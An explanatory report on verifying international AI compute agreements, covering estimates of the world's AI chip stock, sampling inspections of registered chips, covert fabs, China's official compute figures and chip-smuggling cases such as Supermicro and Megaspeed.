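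Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* makes a public version of this comparison. It starts with estimates of how many chips each designer produced, allowing for manufacturing delays and inventory. It then uses a parts list for each chip and assumed yields to calculate how many wafers, memory stacks and packages the chips required, and compares the result with total supply. An inspector would instead work from parts to chips, using the factories' records rather than assumed yields. Because Epoch AI's method starts with known chips, an undeclared one could show up only as supply that the known chips don't account for.

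Inspectors could also avoid estimating the yield if the factory had to keep its failed dies. They would count the working and failed dies and check that the total was 600,000. The MIRI draft's rule about broken chips would require the factory to keep them if the parties extended it to dies. Inspectors would still need to test some of the failed dies, because the factory could label good dies as bad. Chip makers also routinely sell partly defective dies with the faulty sections switched off, so a die that failed one test might still be useful to a secret project.

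### How many registered chips to check

Once chips are registered, inspectors need to confirm that they stay at their registered locations. Shavit proposes random checks in which the inspector names a serial number and the owner must produce that chip, either in the data center or at a neutral site. If the number on the chip matches, the owner has not secretly sold it. The inspector can also look for physical tampering, which a remote attestation might not reveal.

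The number of checks depends on the share of registered chips that are missing. Call this share *q*. One random check finds its chip in place with probability 1 − *q*. If the register is large, *n* checks all find their chips in place with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, this probability must be no more than 5 percent:

(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*)

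When *q* is small, the answer is close to 3/*q*.

| Share of registered chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The same number of missing chips is therefore harder to find in a larger register. If 5,000 chips are missing, inspectors need 59 checks for a register of 100,000 chips but about 6,000 checks for a register of 10 million.

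Shavit's own formula deals with a harder case, in which the chip is present but has taken part in a prohibited training run. The inspector must pick a chip that the run used, and that chip must have saved a copy of the model's weights during the run. For each inspection period, the number of checks *s* is:

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − (*H* / *aTC*)(1 − e<sup>−*fT*<sub>m</sub></sup>))] × *T*<sub>m</sub> / *T*

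Here *p* is the desired chance of detection, *H* the size of the run in FLOP, *a* the FLOP each chip performs in a day, *T* the length of the run in days and *C* the number of chips the owner has. The fraction *H* / *aTC* is the share of those chips that the run needs, and it replaces *q*. The next term is the chance that a chip saved at least one copy during an inspection period of *T*<sub>m</sub> days, if it saves *f* copies a day on average. At Shavit's suggested rate of one copy every ten days, that chance is 95 percent over 30 days. Inspectors can detect a missing chip without a saved copy, so for missing chips this term becomes 1. If the run also lasts exactly one inspection period, the formula reduces to the simpler one above.

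Shavit used it to estimate the staff a worldwide system would need. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90 percent chance of detecting a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within 30 days of its end. This would take about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the system would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. It would need more inspectors as the number of chips in the world grew.

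A government could weaken the sampling by making many companies each contribute a few chips to a secret run, so that an audit of any one company would probably find nothing. Shavit proposes sampling from all owners' chips as if they had a single owner. Owners might also claim that a missing chip had just been shipped elsewhere. Baker would require data centers and warehouses to keep each chip for a minimum time, which would make that excuse harder to use. Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons, so a missing chip would lead to an investigation but would not prove a violation.

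Sampling, like any check of a declared list, works only for chips on the register, so it would not find chips made from the 30,000 hidden dies.

### Secret factories

A state could avoid these checks by making chips in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain infeasible for frontier AI chips in the coming years because such a factory would be so large and complex. They do not analyze in detail what a secret factory would need, but the supply chain supports their view, since the builder would need EUV lithography machines that only ASML sells. Shavit suggests monitoring the supply of lithography equipment to detect new fabs.

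Keeping the factory running would also be difficult. A hidden data center needs little except electricity once its chips are installed, but a chip factory needs regular deliveries of specialized supplies, such as light-sensitive chemicals, very pure gases and the masks that carry the circuit patterns. Al Ramiah and colleagues would put these supplies on a list of controlled goods, along with the machines. The state would also need HBM and advanced packaging, so it would have to build more secret plants or divert supplies from monitored ones.

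Secret production would become easier if a dangerous model took less computing power to train. A state could then manage with fewer or slower chips, which a smaller and simpler factory could make. Tracking EUV machines would then not be enough, because older lithography machines can also produce AI chips. The Chinese company SMIC already makes AI chips without EUV, though in factories that other countries know about. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking both chips and chip-making equipment as the required computing power falls.

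New methods of production could have the same effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that tracking critical equipment would probably prevent covert production for years, but warns that highly capable AI might help a state develop another way to make chips.

A state could also build chip factories openly and then leave the agreement. Those factories could keep producing new chips for much longer than the few years a chip is typically useful. For this reason, the MIRI draft would restrict chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but each transfer of equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China.

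### Chips and parts made before the agreement

Tracking begins when the agreement does, so it cannot cover the millions of chips that companies have already sold. It could also miss unfinished wafers, loose dies and memory stacks that are already in factories and warehouses when monitoring starts. Inspectors would have to count these parts, or a state could later assemble them into chips that never appeared in the production figures. A hidden stockpile of memory would be especially useful to a violator, because comparing memory deliveries with finished chips would not reveal the chips made with it.

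Governments could reduce this problem by starting early. Shavit notes that a system introduced sooner would cover more chips, and Baker recommends building a limited verification system that countries could expand quickly once they had the political will. If chip makers and buyers had kept reliable custody records for two years before an agreement, inspectors would lack them only for chips made earlier.

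## Estimates of the world's stock of AI chips and the share that cannot be traced

Nobody keeps a central record of the AI chips sold so far, so inspectors would have to compare a country's first declaration with an estimate. Verification researchers mostly use Epoch AI's estimate that companies sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) through the end of 2025, including more than 10 million in 2025.

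### Counting chips from revenue

Chip companies rarely disclose how many chips they ship, but they do disclose revenue. For Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, Epoch AI starts with the company's quarterly data center revenue. It splits the part that comes from processors among chip models, mainly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. Epoch AI's price range for an H100 or H200 in 2025 is $22,000 to $30,000, so $10 billion of revenue could represent 333,000 to 455,000 chips.

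Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI estimates the number from what Google pays Broadcom, the chip designer it buys them through. It estimates that Broadcom's revenue from Google was about $12 billion in 2025, and divides revenue by an estimated price per chip. That price is the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and assembly, plus Broadcom's profit. By this method, a TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, and Google pays about $12,000 for it.

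Epoch AI bases its estimate for Amazon's main chip, the Trainium2, on the company's statement in early 2026 that it had 1.4 million of them. For Huawei, it combines shipment estimates from outside analysts. Epoch AI's worldwide estimate leaves out some chip families, such as those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Memory and packaging capacity, together with research on individual companies, suggest that these missing chips provide less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power.

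Few of these inputs are exact, so Epoch AI combines most of them in a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats the process many times. The estimate is the middle result, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 90 percent of results.

The total covers chips that companies have delivered, including some that are not yet running or no longer work. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, if chips take one quarter to install. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but it expects this to make little difference because chips last several years and most of the stock is recent.

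The stock has grown a great deal since then. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. If that rate held, companies sold roughly 16 million H100e in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the total to about 36 million. The calculations below use the older total because the published breakdown by owner that verification researchers have used stops at the end of 2025.

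### How wrong the total could be

Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for particular chips and periods extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Around an estimate of 20 million, that would be 13 million to 30 million. The total is probably more accurate than the individual estimates, because errors for different companies partly cancel out and Nvidia has released some figures.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped, outside China, 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Huang counted each of the two processor dies in a Blackwell package as a GPU, so the usual count would be 3 million. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its Blackwell figure is about 15 percent below Huang's adjusted figure, and Epoch AI has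 not fully explained the difference.

Epoch AI has disclosed two larger mistakes. Its first estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips, based partly on satellite images of Amazon's data centers, was 2.5 million, about 1.8 times the number Amazon later announced. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice in its ownership data, once under Oracle and once under "Other".

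| Gap or error | Approximate size in H100e |
|---|---|
| Blackwell chips in Nvidia's figure but not in Epoch AI's model | 1.2 million |
| Excess in the first Trainium2 estimate, since corrected | 0.7 million |
| Oracle's chips counted twice, since corrected | 1 million |
| Chip families that the estimate leaves out | Under 2 million |
| Chips sold but not yet running at the end of 2025 | 4 million |

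An outside estimate with errors of this size could expose a declaration that left out a large part of a country's stock, but not one that left out 5,000 chips, or even 200,000. Inspectors under an agreement should be able to count more accurately, because manufacturers could show them shipment figures and they would not need to guess at prices. They would still have to find out where the chips went after the first sale.

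### How 20.2 million becomes about a million

Koopmanschap and Barten addressed that question with data from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which divides the estimated stock among the companies that own it. Koopmanschap and Barten give these totals:

| Owner | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI names | 15.7 million | 77.7% |
| Chinese customers as a group | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
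| Other owners | 3.36 million | 16.6% |
| Total | 20.2 million | |

They call these units chips, but the figures are in H100e. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million of a single Nvidia model, the H20, which is already more than the Chinese total of 1.12 million. Those H20s come to only about 224,000 H100e, because Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under American export limits and each one has about 15 percent of an H100's speed.

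Epoch AI traced chips to their owners by estimating each company's share, not by following individual chips. It starts from Nvidia's statements that a few large cloud companies provide about half of its data center revenue. It then divides this revenue among them using analysts' estimates, and adjusts the shares that do not fit a company's capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11 to 13 percent because Meta's spending was growing quickly. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies and counts the rest as "Other".

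Any mistake in the named companies' shares therefore changes the remainder. Nvidia's chips make up most of the 20 million H100e, so moving one percentage point of its sales from Microsoft to "Other" would add at least 100,000 H100e to the apparently untraced stock.

Most of the chips under "Other" probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI thinks the most important group is the smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, at least dozens of them, such as CoreWeave and Nebius. Other chips belong to government-backed projects outside the United States, businesses that run their own models, and research institutions such as the American national laboratories. Some may be in China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into the country by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock.

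Koopmanschap and Barten add the Chinese and "Other" chips to get about 4.5 million. They expect that researchers could trace many of these with more work, which would leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". That figure is a judgment, and they do not show a calculation for it. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

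They use the million missing chips as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since nobody can build a cluster from more chips than are missing. The bound is much too high for most violators, because one party would need to acquire every missing chip to reach it. The chips are more likely to be spread among many owners, most of whom have nothing to do with a secret project.

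But the bound could also be too low. The stock estimate has gaps of about a million H100e, so the number of missing chips could be considerably larger than it appears. More importantly, the calculation treats a chip with a known owner as accounted for, but a government working with its own companies could hide chips that those companies had bought openly. For such a government, the upper bound would be all the chips its companies own that inspectors have not seen.

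### Knowing the owner but not the building

Knowing which company owns AI chips is not enough to tell where they are or who is using them. Microsoft owns data centers in many countries and rents computing power to OpenAI and others, but Epoch AI assigns all of those chips to Microsoft. Epoch AI locates large data centers in a separate catalog, which it compiles from satellite images, permits and company documents. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, the catalog covered 15 percent of the 20.2 million H100e, or about 3 million. Outsiders could thus name the owner of more than three-quarters of the world's AI computing power but locate less than a sixth of it.

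Epoch AI's catalog has since grown to 96 data centers, with enough power for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. The largest by computing power, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100e. Four of the biggest sites together have 3.7 million H100e and use 3.4 gigawatts. If the other sites had the same ratio of computing power to electricity, the whole catalog would contain about 16 million H100e, still less than half of the 36 million that companies may have sold by the end of September 2026. Smaller sites with older chips would lower that share.

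Knowing who owns the chips but not where they are may not matter much for large companies, since inspectors could ask the owner for a list of sites and check it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their chips would be a problem only if a company lied about them, either by its own choice or on its government's orders. Smaller owners would take more work to check, because there are many of them and inspectors do not have a complete list.

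It is easier to estimate which country AI chips are in than which building. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The two figures cover different periods, and the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips.

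Rented chips complicate the count further. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) in other countries through cloud services. Inspectors in China would not find these chips. An agreement would need to settle whether the host country, the owner's country or the user's country must declare a chip. Otherwise each country could leave the declaration to the others.

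### What one percent of the stock could train

Small errors in the count matter because the stock is so large. One percent of 20.2 million H100e is 202,000. Suppose a state hid that many and trained one model on them for 90 days. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 percent of their peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

202,000 × (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

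This is slightly more than the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run as of mid-2026. Developers may have trained newer models with more, but outsiders cannot easily tell. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not publish the training compute of their leading models, although they know it and could release it immediately.

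Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The hidden one percent would be about twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, when it was already one of the world's leading AI developers, but only an eighth of what it had at the end of 2025.

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above a fixed size. The table uses the same assumptions as the example.

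| Limit on a training run | Proposal | Time for 202,000 H100e to reach it | H100e needed to reach it in 90 days | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | MIRI draft agreement | 3.5 hours | 325 | 0.0016% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1.4 days | 3,250 | 0.016% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | 145 days | 325,000 | 1.6% |

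A state could break any of these limits with less than 2 percent of the world's stock, and the two lowest with a tiny fraction of 1 percent. No public estimate is nearly that precise. Even if every chip maker disclosed its records, inspectors would have to trace nearly all chips through resale, repair and disposal to rule out a breach of the MIRI limit by accounting alone.

The example accounts for the chips' computing power but not for the difficulty of hiding them. A cluster of 202,000 H100s would draw at least 200 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding even 100,000 H100e in one facility would be difficult. A state would probably have to divide the chips among several sites. Under the lower limits, hiding them would be much easier, since 325 H100s would need only about half a megawatt with cooling.

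### China's official total and the problem of units

China publishes a national figure for AI computing power that might serve as a check on these estimates. On April 21, 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, announced that the country's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). One EFLOPS is 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second.

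The *South China Morning Post* then reported that China might have a "dark pool" of computing power. Its article, reprinted by The Star as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), compares the ministry's figure with the combined speed of the Chinese machines on the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The ministry's figure is more than 6,000 times larger, but hidden chips do not explain most of the difference.

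The Top500 measures speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need. CGTN (2026) reports that the ministry's total is for 16-bit numbers, which AI chips handle much faster. The *Post* article itself estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would shrink to between 120 and 230 on the Top500's measure, which reduces the ratio to several hundred. The Top500 also includes only computers whose owners submit results, and China has stopped submitting its most advanced machines. The rest of this computing power is not undeclared in the sense that would matter for an agreement, since the Chinese government announced it, but there is no list of chips and sites that somebody could check.

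In 16-bit operations, 1,882 EFLOPS equals about 1.9 million H100e, which is fairly close to independent estimates. Epoch AI's figures for legal and smuggled chips at the end of 2025 add up to about 1.8 million, as do ChinaTalk's, excluding rented chips abroad. The agreement is encouraging, but the independent estimates have wide ranges and describe a slightly earlier date. If the ministry had counted 8-bit operations instead, its total would equal only about 950,000 H100e.

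The ministry's totals can depend heavily on a definition it does not state. It put intelligent computing at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), and its total 15 months later was 21 times as high. If the earlier figure were for 16-bit numbers, it would equal about 91,000 H100e, but analysts think Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, which alone would come to around 150,000 H100e. The ministry therefore probably changed its number format or what it counts, and much of the apparent growth is not new hardware.

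ChinaTalk also tried to check its supply estimate against demand. The supply estimate, including rented chips, was 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A companion article estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. It arrived at a minimum of 558,000 and reached 2.8 million only by assuming that the whole fleet is busy 20 percent of the time. The match is therefore little evidence that 2.8 million is correct, because a different assumption about idle chips would have produced a different total.

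H100e measures only arithmetic speed, so it can understate how well a chip runs trained models, which depends heavily on memory. The H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at this work. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A limit set in H100e could therefore be suitable for restricting training but too loose for restricting the use of trained models.

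Counting chips would not solve this, because chips differ too much in speed. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. A useful declaration would list the number of chips of each model at each site, so that inspectors could convert the counts to whatever unit a rule required.

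## What chip smuggling shows about supply-chain records

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. No AI agreement exists yet, so these smuggling cases are the best available test of whether sales records and occasional inspections can show where chips go.

These export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, do not create a chain of custody. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) propose a new requirement that companies notify BIS whenever they export a controlled chip or its owner changes. They also point out that exporters have little reason to do more than the minimum checks, because they face criminal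 penalties only for willful violations. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what it can investigate inside China.

### How Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The estimate combines two calculations, one starting with chips that left their legitimate supply chains outside China and the other with the dealers who sell smuggled chips inside the country. Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

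For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 90 percent of that computing power. Epoch AI reduced the total because some reports may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undiscovered smuggling.

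The scaling depends on the detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that has come to public attention. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent and a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, although a footnote puts the top of the range at 60. Epoch AI had no chip-smuggling data from which to estimate this rate, so it drew partly on research into the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). It expects chip smuggling to have a higher detection rate than some other illegal trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments.

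A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, reached China. Taking the midpoint of each range, adding the smaller cases and applying Epoch AI's 80 percent figure for the accuracy of reports gives about 153,000 H100e.

| Assumed detection rate | Total diverted to China |
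|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate therefore reproduces almost the whole interval. Epoch AI concedes that the evidence does not allow a confident choice between detection rates of 10 and 80 percent.

Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI can make this estimate because selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and journalists can find them. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, who mostly sold between 204 and 12,000 chips each. For April to July 2025, when the United States was also blocking the H20 and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips, it allows for rates of up to about 40,000 chips a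 year per dealer. It then adds about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion simulation because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the resale figure despite the weighting, because each simulation produces some very high results that pull the average up.

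Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods make unrelated errors. But several cases appear in both calculations, and Epoch AI notes that servers the *Financial Times* found on sale in China may be some of those in the Supermicro indictment. The combined interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

### How the estimates compare

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a partial check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist consider these data patchy and probably unreliable.

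ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure to make an estimate that also covers 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians, shown here in H100e.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% interval for both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are closer in number of chips, at 378,000 and 466,000, than in H100e. Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of the smuggled chips were newer models, each of which is worth more H100e. The agreement is only weak evidence that the totals are right, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI modeled its resale calculation on that same estimate.

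An earlier forecast shows how far off such judgments can be. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50 percent chance that more than 12,500 chips would reach China illegally in 2024 if there was a concerted effort to smuggle them. Their later estimate for that year was 11 times that number.

### Supermicro and the dummy servers

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers for AI data centers. On March 19, 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three people connected to the company, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers, more than it could have stored or used, and that brokers moved most of them on to China.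 The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of the servers in China, from shipments in April and May 2025.

Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom the authorities call a "fixer", pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The charges against the other two defendants remain allegations. Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant, and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

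In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up server exports to China. They include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). If the charges are true, some of the people who helped forge the documents worked for companies whose records a verifier would rely on.

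Inspections did not solve the problem of false records. In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer went to check servers that were supposedly in storage. The indictment alleges that the real servers had already gone to China, and that Sun helped replace them with dummies and lied to the officer. Prosecutors also allege that the group falsified records and put serial numbers on the dummies to fool auditors.

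A serial number on a label doesn't prove that the hardware is real, since the label can be attached to a dummy. Hardware attestation would have been a stronger check because a dummy has no working chip to sign a reply.

An earlier case suggests that inspecting a real installation may not be enough either. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia's staff, but Epoch AI counts its 2,400 chips as diverted and resold in China.

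The Supermicro case also took a long time to become public. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, and the indictment came about 29 months later. BIS had stopped shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer well before the indictment, so officials had suspicions long before outsiders heard of them.

Such a delay would matter under an agreement. The $510 million of servers would contain about 29,000 H100e, based on the average ratio of computing power to price in Epoch AI's estimate of the case. They reached China roughly ten months before the indictment. If one owner had run them together for that time at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could have performed about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 300 times the limit in the MIRI draft agreement. Smugglers probably sold them to many buyers, but a government running a covert project would have kept them together.

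### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000 chips

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, and that Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Based on the difference, Epoch AI estimates that Megaspeed could have diverted between zero and 50,000 GPUs.

The two counts differed by more than a third, but nobody has publicly established where the chips that make up the difference are, or whether both counts covered the same equipment. A verifier under an agreement would make the same comparison.

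The government's investigation has not publicly settled the matter either. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave this chronology:

- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents inspected it with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive.
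- The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which was still continuing on November 16, 2026.

The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed. A week later, Commerce put it and six other companies on the Entity List, which means they need a license for American technology and will normally be refused one. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

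Seventeen months after the on-site check, the US government could publicly describe a risk but not a violation. An inspector under an agreement could be in the same position for just as long. The agreement would have to state how soon an owner must produce or explain missing chips, and what happens if the owner doesn't.

### What public records reveal

Researchers with no inspection powers have found much smaller numbers. *Covert Compute*, a report by the research organization C4ADS (2026), uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It identifies 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also finds that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026,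 as part of much larger contracts with companies that had no credentials for the trade.

At about $30,000 a chip, the shipments would contain around 450 chips. These and the universities' purchases together equal roughly 0.1 percent of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the real volume, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly and covered only six months of government records.

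Public records could still help a small inspectorate decide which of thousands of buyers to visit first. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's ownership through several companies to people who may have ties to China, which is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the company diverted chips.

### Location checks in law and in products

New American rules extend the controls to countries that chips pass through. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from November, requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they report certain information. Exporters must also investigate whether people in China or certain other countries own or control their customers.

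Export rules do not cover a chip's earlier sale inside the United States. A CBS News investigation found that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A chip register under an AI agreement would have to record domestic sales too.

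Checking a chip's location directly would depend less on its owners' records. Grunewald and Fist recommend software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. BIS could make periodic proof a condition of export licenses, and would then learn which chips had stopped reporting and who had exported them.

Congress has considered a similar requirement since May 2025 in the Chip Security Act, which was still a bill in early December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would allow tracking by facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves. The Supermicro defendants allegedly used deception to pass checks similar to the first two. Only the signals would give a verifier evidence that does not come from the owner's paperwork.

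The industry has publicly questioned whether signals are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked it to confirm this.

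In November, lawmakers were considering adding three chip-security bills, including the act, to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on December 3 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills. The most important of them would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. A longer ban would make smuggling more profitable, whether or not the chips had to report their location. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips reached China illegally during the months in 2025 when the H20 was blocked.

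Nvidia already has monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, but data center operators choose whether to install it, and smugglers have no reason to. For the same reason, a voluntary tool would do little to help verify an agreement unless the parties treated every chip that failed to report as missing.

### How far smuggling resembles a breach by a state

The smuggling cases probably make chip tracking look harder than it would be under an agreement. BIS tried to follow chips through countries where it had few officers and into China, where it could hardly investigate. An agreement would give inspectors a register of owners, advance notice of every move and access to sites in China. Shavit's proposed inspectorate of 232 people would be small by international standards but far larger than the BIS staff in Asia. China would also have to ban the open trade in smuggled chips, which it has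 no reason to suppress now.

A shipment that reaches China has defeated export controls even if investigators find out about it later. Under an agreement, however, finding one shipment could be enough to expose a state's whole program. If a state used ten separate schemes and inspectors had an independent 25 percent chance of discovering each, they would have a 94 percent chance of discovering at least one. They would still have to show that the government was behind it, since a captured broker might have been working only for profit.

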